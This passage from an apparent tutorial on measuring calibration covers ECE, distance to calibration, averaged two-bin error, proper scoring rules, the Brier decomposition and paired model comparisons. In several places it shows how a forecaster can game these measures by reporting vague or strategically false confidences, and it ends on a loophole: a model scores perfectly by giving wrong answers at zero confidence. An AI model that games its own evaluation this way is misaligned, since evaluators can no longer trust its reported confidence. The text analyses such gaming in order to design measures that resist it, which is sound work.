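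Using fewer bins reduces the noise but can hide real errors. With a single bin, each of the four example systems has an average confidence of 0.5 and half its claims are true, so even Inverted gets an ECE of 0. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, mention letting the number of bins grow as the cube root of the number of claims, which gives ten bins for 1,000 claims. ECE figures are hard to compare unless they come from the same bins and similar numbers of claims.

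### Why a vaguer forecaster gets a lower ECE

Measuring calibration can go badly wrong if we group only claims with exactly the same confidence instead of using bins. Hartline and colleagues give an example in which each claim has its own true probability, drawn at random from between 1/3 and 2/3. One forecaster knows these probabilities and reports them exactly. Another always says 0.5.

The knowledgeable forecaster almost never gives the same number twice, so each claim forms its own group. The share of true claims in such a group is either 0 or 1, and the reported number lies between 1/3 and 2/3, so every gap is at least 1/3. The average gap is about 0.48, and collecting more claims doesn't reduce it. The forecaster who always says 0.5 has all the claims in one group, and with 1,000 claims the expected ECE is about 0.013. Always saying 0.51, which is slightly wrong, raises it to only about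 0.015.

Bins make the difference smaller without removing the underlying problem. Take any set of confidences and replace each one with their overall average, $\bar c$. If $\bar y$ is the share of all claims that are true, then

$$|\bar c - \bar y| = \left|\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\bar c_b - \bar y_b)\right| \le \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\left|\bar c_b - \bar y_b\right|$$

The left side is the ECE after the replacement and the right side is the ECE before it. The inequality holds for any outcomes, so the replacement never raises a model's ECE, even though it gives every claim the same number and discards all the model's information about individual claims. Hartline and colleagues prove the same for all the calibration measures known before theirs.

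A calibration measure is called truthful if a forecaster minimises the expected error under that measure by reporting the true probabilities. Evans and colleagues used "truthful" differently, for systems that make true statements. $p$ can instead stand for what the forecaster believes, if true probabilities seem odd for claims that are already either true or false. A truthful measure then gives the forecaster no reason to report anything other than that belief.

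A useful measure must also be complete and sound. It is complete if a calibrated forecaster's expected error shrinks to zero as the sample grows, and sound if a miscalibrated forecaster's does not. Unbinned ECE isn't complete, since it gives the knowledgeable forecaster an error of 0.48. The Brier score is truthful but isn't complete either, since Constant gets 0.25 however many claims there are.

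### Distance to calibration

ECE can also change sharply when the confidences change very slightly. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.51 to 500 true claims and 0.49 to 500 false ones. With ten bins, the boundary at 0.5 separates the two groups and ECE is 0.49. With eleven bins, both groups fall in the middle bin and ECE is 0. Rounding the confidences to one decimal place would make the forecaster perfectly calibrated. Gopalan and Hu use a similar example to argue that a large ECE may not mean much, since a tiny adjustment to the confidences can remove it.

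The distance to calibration is the smallest average change in the confidences that would make them calibrated. For this forecaster it is at most 0.01, because changing every confidence to 0.5 makes them calibrated. For Inverted it is at most 0.4, because changing every confidence to 0.5 also makes them calibrated but moves each one by 0.4.

The smooth calibration error is a closely related measure. It multiplies each gap by a weight that depends on the confidence, and chooses the weights to make the total as large as possible:

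$$\max_w\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(c_i)\,(c_i - y_i)$$

Here $c_i$ and $y_i$ are the confidence and outcome of claim $i$. The weights lie between −1 and 1, and the weights of two confidences can differ by no more than the confidences themselves. Without the limit on differences, the best weight for each confidence would be 1 or −1, depending on the direction of its gap, and the result would be the unbinned ECE. With the limit, claims at 0.49 and 0.51 must have nearly equal weights, so their opposite gaps almost cancel and leave an error of about 0.005. The smooth calibration error is always between half and twice the distance to calibration, using Hartline and colleagues' version of that distance.

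Whether the forecaster with 0.49 and 0.51 is nearly calibrated or badly miscalibrated depends on what the reader loses. Someone who relies only on claims above 0.6 will ignore all 1,000 claims, even though every claim at 0.51 is true. ECE reflects this missed opportunity, unlike the smoother measures, but it can change drastically when an evaluator adds one bin, and they don't.

### Averaged two-bin calibration error

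Neither smooth calibration error nor distance to calibration is perfectly truthful. Hartline and colleagues therefore constructed one that is, the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB). It uses two bins and puts the boundary $q$ between them at a random point from 0 to 1. In each bin, the evaluator adds up the differences between confidence and outcome and squares the total. ATB is the sum of the two squares divided by $n^2$, averaged over all positions of the boundary:

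$$\mathrm{ATB}(c, y) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\frac{1}{n^2}\left(\Big(\sum_{i:\,c_i<q}(c_i-y_i)\Big)^2 + \Big(\sum_{i:\,c_i\ge q}(c_i-y_i)\Big)^2\right)\right]$$

The totals change only when the boundary passes one of the confidences, so a program can sort the claims by confidence, keep running totals and weight each result by the distance to the next confidence, without any simulation.

ATB is truthful because of an identity with three terms. If the claims are true independently of one another, with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, then

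$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[\mathrm{ATB}(c,y)\big] = \mathrm{ATB}(c,p) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)$$

The left side is the error an evaluator should expect to measure. The first term on the right is the error against the true probabilities, which is never negative and is zero if the forecaster reports those probabilities. The last term is noise from the outcomes, and the forecaster's reports don't affect it.

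This is because the expected square of any random quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance. For a fixed boundary, the total of $c_i - y_i$ in a bin has a mean equal to the total of $c_i - p_i$. Its variance is the total of $p_i(1-p_i)$, because the variances of independent outcomes add. Adding the expected squares for the two bins therefore gives the bins' squared total errors against the true probabilities, plus the variances of all $n$ claims. Moving a claim from one bin to the other moves its variance too, but doesn't change the sum of the variances.

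Ordinary binned ECE with squared gaps lacks this property because it divides by the number of claims in each bin. If each claim has variance $v$, the noise in that measure is $kv/n$, where $k$ is the number of bins in use. A forecaster who uses ten bins therefore gets ten times as much noise as one who uses a single bin, which is a reason to be vague. Bins with equal numbers of claims would also solve this problem.

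A case with two claims is small enough to work out by hand. Let the true probabilities be 0.2 and 0.8, and suppose the forecaster reports exactly these. The boundary falls between the two confidences with probability 0.6, and otherwise both claims are in the same bin. If the first claim is false and the second true, the differences are 0.2 and −0.2. Together they add up to 0, and separately their squares add up to 0.08, so ATB is (0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.08)/4 = 0.012. The other outcomes work the same way:

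| First claim, second claim | Probability | Squared total, same bin | Sum of squares, separate bins | ATB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true | 0.64 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.012 |
| False, false | 0.16 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.202 |
| True, true | 0.16 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.202 |
| True, false | 0.04 | 0 | 1.28 | 0.192 |

Weighting each ATB by its probability gives an expected error of 0.08. The identity gives the same figure directly, since the first term is zero and the noise is (0.16 + 0.16)/4 = 0.08. Here is how the forecaster would do, on average, with other reports:

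| Report | Expected ECE, without bins | Expected ATB |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 (the truth) | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

A forecaster can lower its expected ECE by exaggerating, and lower it further by reporting 0.5 for both claims. Exaggerating raises its expected ATB, but reporting 0.5 twice gives the same expected ATB as reporting the true probabilities. This tie depends on the two claims being fixed in advance. If the evaluator instead draws each claim at random, with true probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 equally likely, the expected ATB is 0.125 for always reporting 0.5 and still 0.08 for reporting the truth. Hartline and colleagues prove that under random sampling, reporting the truth is the only way to minimise the expected ATB.

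That advantage soon becomes tiny. For a calibrated forecaster and randomly drawn claims, the expected ATB equals the expected Brier score divided by $n$. With 1,000 claims, Constant should get about 0.00025 and Calibrated about 0.00009. The difference is negligible next to the 0.004 that Overconfident gets on the original 1,000 claims:

| System | ECE | Smooth calibration error | ATB |
|---|---|---|---|
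| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calibrated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 0.09 | 0.044 | 0.004 |
| Inverted | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.256 |

ATB removes the incentive to misreport, but because it still measures calibration, it barely distinguishes a forecaster who knows a lot from one who knows only the base rate. Its values look deceptively small because it squares the errors, so it is more useful to compare them with $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of claims. A calibrated forecaster gets an ATB of at most $1/n$ at least three times out of four. For 1,000 claims, $1/n$ is 0.001, so an ATB of 0.004 is clearly too high.

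The identity also assumes that outcomes are independent, which may not hold for a language model's claims. If a model confuses two people with the same name, many of the claims in its biography of one of them will be false together. The noise then depends on which claims share a bin, and the forecaster can influence that.

### Forecasts made one after another

So far, the forecaster has made all its predictions before seeing any outcomes, as a model does on a fixed test. A model that forecasts events over several months may learn how its earlier forecasts turned out before making the next. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) shows that the model can then use later forecasts to offset earlier errors in its measured calibration.

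In one of their examples, the first third of the events are fair coin tosses, the next third are certain not to happen and the last third are certain to happen. Suppose there are 100 of each and 54 of the tosses come up heads. An honest forecaster says 0.5, then 0, then 1, and has an ECE of 0.04 × 100/300, or about 0.013. A strategic forecaster also says 0.5 for eight of the impossible events, even though it knows they won't happen. It has then said 0.5 for 108 events, of which 54 happened, which lowers its ECE to 0.

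Gokul and colleagues prove that, in sequential prediction, no complete and sound calibration measure can be perfectly truthful, even if the events are independent. They start with a long calibrated record and replace its entries, one at a time, with entries from a miscalibrated source. Under a complete and sound measure, the expected error must be higher at the end than at the start, so at least one replacement must raise it. They then construct a series of events in which an honest forecaster may reach that point, where the truth would raise its expected error and a false report would not.

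This is less damaging than it sounds, because the forecaster may need extraordinary luck before lying lowers the measured error. For example, if 50 fair coin tosses all come up tails and the next 50 events are certain to happen, forecasting 0.5 throughout looks perfectly calibrated, but the chance of 50 tails in a row is $2^{-50}$. Gokul and colleagues also construct complete and sound measures that are nearly truthful. They subtract an allowance for sampling error from the smooth calibration error, treat negative results as zero, and add a small multiple of the mean squared error. As the number of forecasts grows, the ratio of the honest forecaster's expected error to the lowest achievable expected error approaches 1 almost exponentially fast.

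### Low calibration error in Hindi

Calibration without discrimination also occurs in real models. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, tested a way of getting a confidence from token probabilities without asking the model for a judgement. They put a claim after the words "The following statement is factually true:" and compute how likely the model is to write it. Then they do the same with "false" in place of "true". If the claim $s$ has $L$ tokens and $q$ is the probability the model gives it,

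$$\text{confidence} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log q(s \mid \text{true}) - \log q(s \mid \text{false})}{L}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

In practice they average the fraction over five differently worded pairs of introductions. The method follows Bayes' rule: the probability that a claim is true depends on the base rate of true statements and on how much more likely the claim is among true statements than among false ones. The formula above assumes a base rate of 0.5. A rare word makes a claim less likely after either introduction, so its effect largely cancels. Srey and colleagues prove that, if the base rate is right, the limit on calibration error is tighter when the errors in the two log probabilities match more closely.

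They applied this to 48,680 short statements, made up of the same claims in eight languages, using 24 models with up to 14 billion parameters. ECE, with ten bins, was lowest in the languages where the method was worst at telling true claims from false ones:

| Language | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.158 | 0.231 | 0.78 |
| Spanish | 0.140 | 0.238 | 0.73 |
| German | 0.121 | 0.240 | 0.71 |
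| Thai | 0.064 | 0.246 | 0.60 |
| Hindi | 0.060 | 0.248 | 0.58 |

Srey and colleagues describe the true and false statements as balanced. If exactly half are true, a forecaster that always gives a probability of 0.5 gets an ECE of 0, a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.5. The Hindi results are close to these scores, and the constant forecast would have a lower ECE. The comparison doesn't require an exact balance, because the constant forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 at any base rate and an ECE below 0.06 whenever between 44% and 56% of the statements are true.

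Srey and colleagues reach much the same conclusion, attributing the low ECE partly to confidences falling in a narrow range. Dividing the difference in log probability by the number of tokens probably contributes to this. If a 20-token claim has a log probability that is 4 higher after "true" than after "false", the confidence would be 0.98 without the division, but is 0.55 with it.

This affects which method appears to be best. Averaged over all eight languages, the contrastive method had the lowest ECE of the ten methods in the study, at 0.115. The runner-up, a score based on the probability of the claim itself, averaged 0.129 but had a lower ECE than the contrastive method in six of the eight languages. Without Hindi and Thai, the averages are 0.133 for the contrastive method and 0.114 for the runner-up. The contrastive method is better at discrimination, with an average AUROC of 0.69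 against the runner-up's 0.57, but ECE doesn't measure discrimination.

The same pattern appears when models receive further training. The contrastive method's ECE improved from 0.140 on base models to 0.088 on instruction-tuned models prompted in a chat format, but its AUROC worsened from 0.74 to 0.65.

Confidences close to 0.5 also match the observed frequencies only when about half the claims are true. When Srey and colleagues varied the share of false claims from 10% to 90%, ECE rose from about 0.1 to as much as 0.4. A constant forecast of 0.5 would get an ECE of 0.4 at either extreme. Adjusting the formula to the correct base rate brought ECE down to as little as 0.04 and left AUROC unchanged. Someone who applies the method to a model's own answers usually won't know the base rate, so they can't make this correction without checking some of the answers.

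No such adjustment can fix the weak discrimination in Hindi, where none of the ten methods had an AUROC above 0.65. Srey and colleagues instead trained a model with 4 billion parameters to give each Hindi claim the same contrast between "true" and "false" as its English translation, without using labels for which claims were true. Its AUROC on new Hindi claims rose from 0.57 to 0.705, compared with 0.88 in English.

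## Proper scoring rules and their parts

A vague forecaster can get a low calibration error, and a forecaster with badly scaled probabilities can get a high AUROC. A scoring rule can avoid both problems by comparing each confidence with its own outcome, without bins, and averaging the results. Depending on the formula, a forecaster who knows it may score better by reporting something other than what it believes. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, warned that weather forecasters could end up "playing the system", choosing forecasts for their effect on the score.

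A scoring rule gives a claim the score $S(c,1)$ if it is true and $S(c,0)$ if it is false, where $c$ is the confidence. If the forecaster believes that the claim is true with probability $p$, the score it expects from reporting $c$ is

$$S(c,p) = p\,S(c,1) + (1-p)\,S(c,0)$$

Lower scores are better here, a convention that *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) describes as usual in recent work. A scoring rule is proper if, for every belief $p$, no report has a lower expected score under $p$ than $p$ itself. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected score. Hartline and colleagues call much the same property truthfulness for calibration measures.

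### Squared and absolute error

The Brier score of a single claim is the squared difference between confidence and outcome, so it is $(1-c)^2$ for a true claim and $c^2$ for a false one. Its expected value is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = c^2 - 2pc + p = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on $c$, and $(c-p)^2$ is zero if $c = p$ and positive otherwise. Only reporting $p$ therefore gives the lowest expected score, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

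Absolute error looks just as natural, but it isn't proper. Its expected value is

$$p(1-c) + (1-p)c = p + (1-2p)\,c$$

This is a straight line in $c$, so its lowest point is at one end. A forecaster who believes 0.7 expects an error of 0.42 if it says 0.7 and only 0.3 if it says 1. As Jolliffe and Stephenson point out in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, a forecaster can lower its expected error by moving its forecast to 0 or 1. The only exception is a belief of exactly 0.5, for which every report has the same expected error.

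*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) notes that the share of claims on which the forecaster is on the wrong side of 0.5 is a proper score but not a strictly proper one. A forecaster who believes a claim has probability 0.7 gets the best expected score by reporting 0.7, but would get the same expected score by reporting 0.51 or 1.

### Log loss and the spherical score

Two other strictly proper scores are common. Both depend on $r$, the probability that the forecaster gave to what turned out to be the case, which is $c$ for a true claim and $1-c$ for a false one:

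$$\text{log loss} = -\log_2 r, \qquad \text{spherical score} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + (1-r)^2}}$$

The slope of the expected log loss with respect to $c$ is a positive constant times $(c-p)/(c(1-c))$. The slope is negative when $c$ is below $p$ and positive when $c$ is above it, so the expected loss is lowest at $c=p$. For the spherical score, higher is better. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, explain this score using the angle between the vectors of forecast and true probabilities. The expected score is highest when the two vectors point in the same direction.

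These are the averages for the four example systems:

| System | Absolute error | Brier score | Log loss (bits) | Spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.707 |
| Calibrated | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.469 | 0.906 |
| Overconfident | 0.108 | 0.0981 | 0.677 | 0.901 |
| Inverted | 0.82 | 0.73 | 3.005 | 0.199 |

Calibrated, for example, has a squared error of 0.01 on 900 claims and 0.81 on the other 100, which average 0.09. All three strictly proper scores put Calibrated first, whereas absolute error puts Overconfident first. (Brier's original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and its values are twice as large as those in the table.)

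### Uncertainty, resolution and reliability

The Brier score combines calibration with how much the forecasts distinguish between claims, and an evaluator can separate the two. Group the claims by confidence. Suppose group $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ claims, with confidence $c_k$ and a share $\bar y_k$ of true claims. The algebra that proved propriety also works within the group if $\bar y_k$ replaces $p$, so the group's average squared error is $(c_k-\bar y_k)^2 + \bar y_k(1-\bar y_k)$. Averaging over the groups gives

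$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(c_k-\bar y_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\bar y_k(1-\bar y_k)$$

Let $\bar y$ be the share of all claims that are true. The weighted average of $\bar y_k$ is $\bar y$, and the weighted average of $\bar y_k^2$ is $\bar y^2$ plus the variance of $\bar y_k$ across the groups. The second sum is therefore $\bar y(1-\bar y)$ minus that variance, and

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(c_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}$$

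Uncertainty depends only on the test. Resolution measures how far the share of true claims in each group is from the base rate, and higher resolution lowers the score. Reliability is a calibration error with squared gaps, so a reliable forecaster has a low value, despite the term's name.

| System | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
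| Calibrated | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Overconfident | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.0081 | 0.0981 |
| Inverted | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published this split in 1973. Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that each part can also be expressed using Brier scores. Recalibrating the forecasts means replacing each confidence with the share of true claims in its group. Reliability is how much recalibration lowers the score. Resolution is how much lower the recalibrated forecasts score than a constant forecast of the base rate, and uncertainty is the score of that constant forecast. Recalibrating Overconfident or Inverted produces exactly Calibrated's confidences, so both scores would fall to 0.09.

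Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can fix poor reliability but cannot add resolution. Inverted is therefore far more useful than Constant to someone who can recalibrate it, even though its Brier score is nearly three times as high.

The size of the parts depends on which corrections the evaluator allows. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, recommend corrections that never reverse the order of the confidences, because many users rely on the ranking. Isotonic regression, a standard method of this kind, finds the best-fitting frequencies that never fall as confidence rises. Inverted's frequencies fall from 0.9 to 0.1 as confidence rises, so isotonic regression assigns 0.5 to everything. Recalibration then improves the score by 0.73 − 0.25 = 0.48, and resolution is zero.

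### Estimating the parts

On a small test, the parts are less reliable than the total. If every claim has a different confidence, each group holds one claim and its share of true claims is 0 or 1. Resolution then equals uncertainty even if the confidences are random numbers, as if the forecaster could tell every true claim from every false one.

Grouping the claims more coarsely reduces this error but doesn't remove it. Suppose half of 100 claims are true, and a forecaster assigns ten confidences to them at random, ten claims to each. Its resolution should be zero but will average about 0.02. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* finds the same bias in proper scores generally, with the split giving too optimistic an estimate of the score that recalibration could achieve. The remedy is to fit the correction on one set of claims and test it on another.

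Using bins can also mean that the parts no longer add up to the Brier score. The earlier forecaster who gave 0.51 to 500 true claims and 0.49 to 500 false ones has a Brier score of 0.49², or 0.2401. With eleven bins, all its claims share one bin, so resolution and reliability are both zero and the parts add up to 0.25. Siegert explains that the formula now describes a different set of forecasts, in which the bin's average replaces each confidence.

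The parts add up again if they are defined as differences in scores, as Siegert suggests. But in this example, replacing each confidence with its bin's frequency raises the score from 0.2401 to 0.25, so reliability is negative. Siegert takes a negative value as a sign that the recalibration is worse than none. Leaving the confidences unchanged gives a reliability of 0 and a resolution of 0.0099.

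### The same split for every proper score

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves that every strictly proper score splits in this way. Define the entropy of a score as $e(p) = S(p,p)$, the expected score of a forecaster who reports the true probability, and its divergence as $d(c,p) = S(c,p) - S(p,p)$, the extra penalty for reporting $c$ instead. Then

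$$\text{average score} = e(\bar y) - \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,d(\bar y,\bar y_k) + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,d(c_k,\bar y_k)$$

For the Brier score, $e(p)$ is $p(1-p)$ and $d(c,p)$ is $(c-p)^2$, which gives the earlier formula. For log loss, $e$ is the entropy in bits and resolution is the mutual information between confidence and outcome.

Bröcker regards this as a justification for proper scores, since people have reasons to want reliable and informative forecasts whether or not anyone scores them. He also defines "more informative" precisely. Forecaster A is sufficient for forecaster B if someone who sees only A's forecasts could imitate B's by adding suitable random noise. A then has at least as much resolution as B under every strictly proper score. For example, Calibrated is sufficient for Constant, because anyone can ignore Calibrated's forecasts and say 0.5.

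Resolution also depends on how much information was available. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado use an example equivalent to Constant. Of Constant's Brier score of 0.25, 0.16 comes from ignoring the difference between the groups, and the other 0.09 is the lowest score possible for a forecaster who knows only which group a case belongs to. Recalibration removes neither part. A forecaster who could also tell true claims from false ones within group A would score below 0.09.

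### Choosing between the Brier score and log loss

The ranking of two calibrated forecasters can depend on the scoring rule. For example, a specialist might know the answer to 600 of the 1,000 claims, assigning probability 1 to the 300 that are true and 0 to the 300 that are false. It assigns 0.5 to the other 400, half of which are also true.

| System | Brier score | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
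| Calibrated | 0.09 | 0.469 |
| Specialist | 0.10 | 0.4 |

Which forecaster is better depends on the reader's payoffs, so neither score is wrong. If relying on a true claim gains 1 point and relying on a false one loses 1 point, Calibrated is worth 450 − 50 = 400 points and the specialist 300. If relying on a false claim loses 19 points, Calibrated is worth nothing, as before, while the specialist is still worth 300. The specialist is the better choice once relying on a false claim loses more than 3 points.

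The Brier score and log loss weight such decisions differently. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) reviews a theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish that a proper score is in effect a weighted total of losses over many yes/no decisions. Each decision has a threshold $q$, which was 0.1 in the umbrella example. The loss is $q$ for acting needlessly and $1-q$ for failing to act when needed. The Brier score gives all thresholds equal weight. Log loss weights them by $1/(q(1-q))$, so a threshold of 0.01 or 0.99 counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.5.

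This makes log loss much harsher on confident errors:

| Confidence in a false claim | Brier score | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 3.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 6.6 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

Overconfident's Brier score is 9% higher than Calibrated's, but its log loss is 44% higher. A single false claim given 100% confidence makes the average log loss infinite, however good the other forecasts are. This can easily happen with language models. If confidence is measured as the share of sampled answers that agree, for example, ten matching answers give a confidence of 100%. Evaluators can cap the confidences to avoid an infinite loss, but the result then depends on the cap. One such error has a log loss of 6.6 bits with a cap of 99% and 19.9 bits with a cap of 99.9999%.

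The Brier score has the opposite weakness, since it can penalize a forecaster only slightly for ruling out labels that might occur. Shao and colleagues consider a case with 100 possible labels, where the correct forecast gives probability 0.901 to one label and 0.001 to each of the others. A forecaster who instead gives the first label probability 1, and the others 0, has an infinite expected log loss. Shao and colleagues use versions of the Brier and spherical scores where higher is better, and on these the expected score falls only from 0.8119 to 0.8020 (Brier) and from 0.9011 to 0.9010 (spherical).

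Rare events show the same contrast. Suppose a kind of error occurs once in 1,000 answers and a forecaster puts its chance at one in a million. Compared with forecasting 0.001, this raises the expected Brier score by 0.1% and the expected log loss by 75%. But the difference in log loss comes almost entirely from the few answers where the error occurs. A test of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing no such errors, in which case the forecaster who said one in a million gets the better score.

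Log loss depends only on the probability given to the correct answer, even when a question has more than two possible answers. Suppose two models both give the correct answer a probability of 0.5, but the first puts the remaining 0.5 on one wrong answer and the second spreads it evenly over five. Both have a log loss of 1 bit, but their Brier scores, in the original version that adds up the squared errors for all the answers, are 0.5 and 0.3. Apart from changes of scale and similar adjustments, log loss is the only proper score for such questions that ignores how probability is divided among the wrong answers. Shao and colleagues give this as the main reason log loss dominates language modelling, where nobody can list the probability of every possible text. People disagree about whether this property is a virtue. Gneiting and Raftery cite an argument that only the probability near the true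 value should count, and note that atmospheric scientists have instead wanted scores that give credit for near misses.

The Brier score is the safer default when a model states its confidence in round numbers, including 0% and 100%. Log loss is the better choice, despite its instability, when the difference between 99% and 99.99% matters and the test is large enough to measure it.

### Predicting the average

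In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) object to using ECE and the Brier score for the claims in long answers. They argue that a model can do well on either by giving every claim a confidence equal to the dataset's average accuracy, without separating true claims from false ones. They therefore put more weight on AUROC.

A constant forecast of the base rate gets a perfect ECE of 0. It has no reliability error and no resolution, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty term. A calibrated forecaster that gives different claims different probabilities gets a lower Brier score, which is better. ECE and the Brier score can therefore disagree, as in the multilingual results of Srey and colleagues, where Hindi had the better ECE but English had the better Brier score.

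The objection has more force when someone reads a Brier score without knowing the base rate. If 95% of the claims are true, always saying 0.95 gets 0.0475, which looks better than Calibrated's 0.09 on a harder test. The Brier skill score corrects for this by comparing the forecaster with the constant forecast:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{\bar y(1-\bar y)} = \frac{\text{resolution} - \text{reliability}}{\text{uncertainty}}$$

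A perfect forecaster scores 1, and a constant forecast of the base rate scores 0. Of the four systems, Constant scores 0, Calibrated 0.64, Overconfident 0.61 and Inverted −1.92.

Liu and Wang's own results show what this adds. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to break its answers into claims and give each one a confidence. The skill scores below follow from the accuracy and Brier scores they report, assuming that both cover the same claims:

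| Test and stage of training | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant forecast | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench, before calibration training | 78.1% | 0.200 | 0.171 | −0.17 |
| FactBench, after all training | 84.4% | 0.195 | 0.132 | −0.48 |
| Biographies, original model | 45.7% | 0.239 | 0.248 | 0.04 |
| Biographies, after all training | 65.9% | 0.268 | 0.225 | −0.19 |

On FactBench, a test of long factual answers, the Brier score improved slightly while skill got much worse. The answers had become more accurate, so a constant forecast's score would also have improved, and the model's confidences fell further behind that baseline. AUROC rose from 0.605 to 0.667 over the same training, so the confidences ranked the claims better, but their values were too far off to use as probabilities without recalibration.

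Liu and Wang attribute the original model's better calibration scores on biographies mainly to its low accuracy, which happened to match its uniformly low confidence. That may explain its ECE but not its Brier score. A constant forecast that matches the accuracy gets a worse Brier score at 45.7% than at 65.9%, and the original model still beat that forecast.

A strictly proper score must favour the average over other constant forecasts. If a forecaster knows only that 90% of the claims are true, it gives each one a probability of 0.9, so saying 0.9 must have a better expected score than saying 0.5 or 1. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove more generally that no proper score that averages over separate claims can give all constant forecasts the same expected score. Brier saw this as an advantage, since a forecaster with no skill does best by giving the usual frequency of rain instead of always predicting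 the more common weather. In his example, it rained on three days out of ten. Always saying 0.3 scores 0.21 on the modern scale, and always ruling out rain scores 0.3.

Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, because the denominator depends on the same outcomes as the score. The incentive to misreport shrinks as the test set grows, and Jolliffe and Stephenson note that it disappears if the base rate comes from other data.

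The constant forecast can also be too easy to beat. In the earlier test, 95% of geography answers and 65% of medical answers were correct. A model that recognises only the topic and forecasts 0.95 for geography and 0.65 for medicine gets a Brier score of 0.1375, which is a skill of 0.14 against the overall base rate of 0.8. Its skill is 0 against a reference forecast that uses each topic's base rate. Siegert likewise recommends that the reference be the best forecast easily available without the system under test.

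### Accuracy as the aim of belief

The philosophers James Joyce and Richard Pettigrew argue that the goal in forming degrees of belief is accuracy, meaning closeness to the truth, and that strictly proper scores measure inaccuracy. On this view, the laws of probability follow from the pursuit of accuracy. Suppose someone believes a claim to degree 0.7 and its negation to degree 0.6, which breaks those laws because the two should add up to 1. The squared errors add up to 0.45 if the claim is true and 0.65 if it is false. Degrees of 0.55 and 0.45 would give 0.405 and 0.605, so they are more accurate either way. One objection is that this result depends on the choice of score. With absolute error, both pairs get 0.9 if the claim is true and 1.1 if it is false, so the beliefs that break the laws are no less accurate. A common reply is that absolute error can't be the right measure, because someone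 who believes a claim to degree 0.7 would expect to become more accurate by moving to 1. But that counts against absolute error only if 0.7 was a reasonable degree of belief, which is part of what the argument was meant to establish.

### Comparing two models

Gneiting and Raftery point out that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same cases, since otherwise one forecaster may simply have had easier ones. Using the same claims also allows a much more precise comparison. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two models' confidences in claim $i$, the evaluator calculates the difference in Brier score for each claim,

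$$d_i = (a_i-y_i)^2 - (b_i-y_i)^2$$

and then the average difference $\bar d$. Its standard error, which measures how much $\bar d$ would typically vary from one test to another, is $s_d/\sqrt n$, where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences.

Overconfident's squared error is lower than Calibrated's by 0.0099 on 900 claims and higher by 0.1701 on the other 100. The average difference is 0.0081 and the standard deviation is 0.054, so with 1,000 claims the standard error is 0.0017. The difference is almost five standard errors from zero, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.005 to 0.011. With only 100 claims, the standard error would be 0.0054 and the same difference could easily be due to chance.

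If the two systems had been tested on separate sets of 1,000 claims, the standard error would have been 0.012, larger than the difference between the systems. Both systems do badly on the same 100 claims, and pairing cancels most of the variation those claims cause. Without pairing, the evaluator would need about 49 times as many claims to get the same precision.

The formula for the standard error assumes that the claims are independent. If the 1,000 claims came from 50 biographies with 20 claims each, and the differences within a biography had a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the average difference would be 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times as large. The standard error would rise from 0.0017 to 0.0037, and the average difference would be only about two standard errors from zero. A simple way to account for this correlation is to average the differences within each biography and calculate the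 standard error from the 50 averages.

Pairing by claim also requires both models to judge the same claims. When each model writes its own answers, both the outcomes and the confidences differ, so a lower Brier score may reflect more accurate answers, better judgement of those answers, or both.

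## Scoring a model that chooses its own answer or declines to answer

Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't choose whether it rains, a language model that answers a question chooses the claim its confidence refers to. This creates a loophole in every measure described so far. If a model answers "Atlantis" to every question about capital cities and gives each answer a confidence of 0, its ECE, Brier score and log loss are all 0, the best possible value for each.

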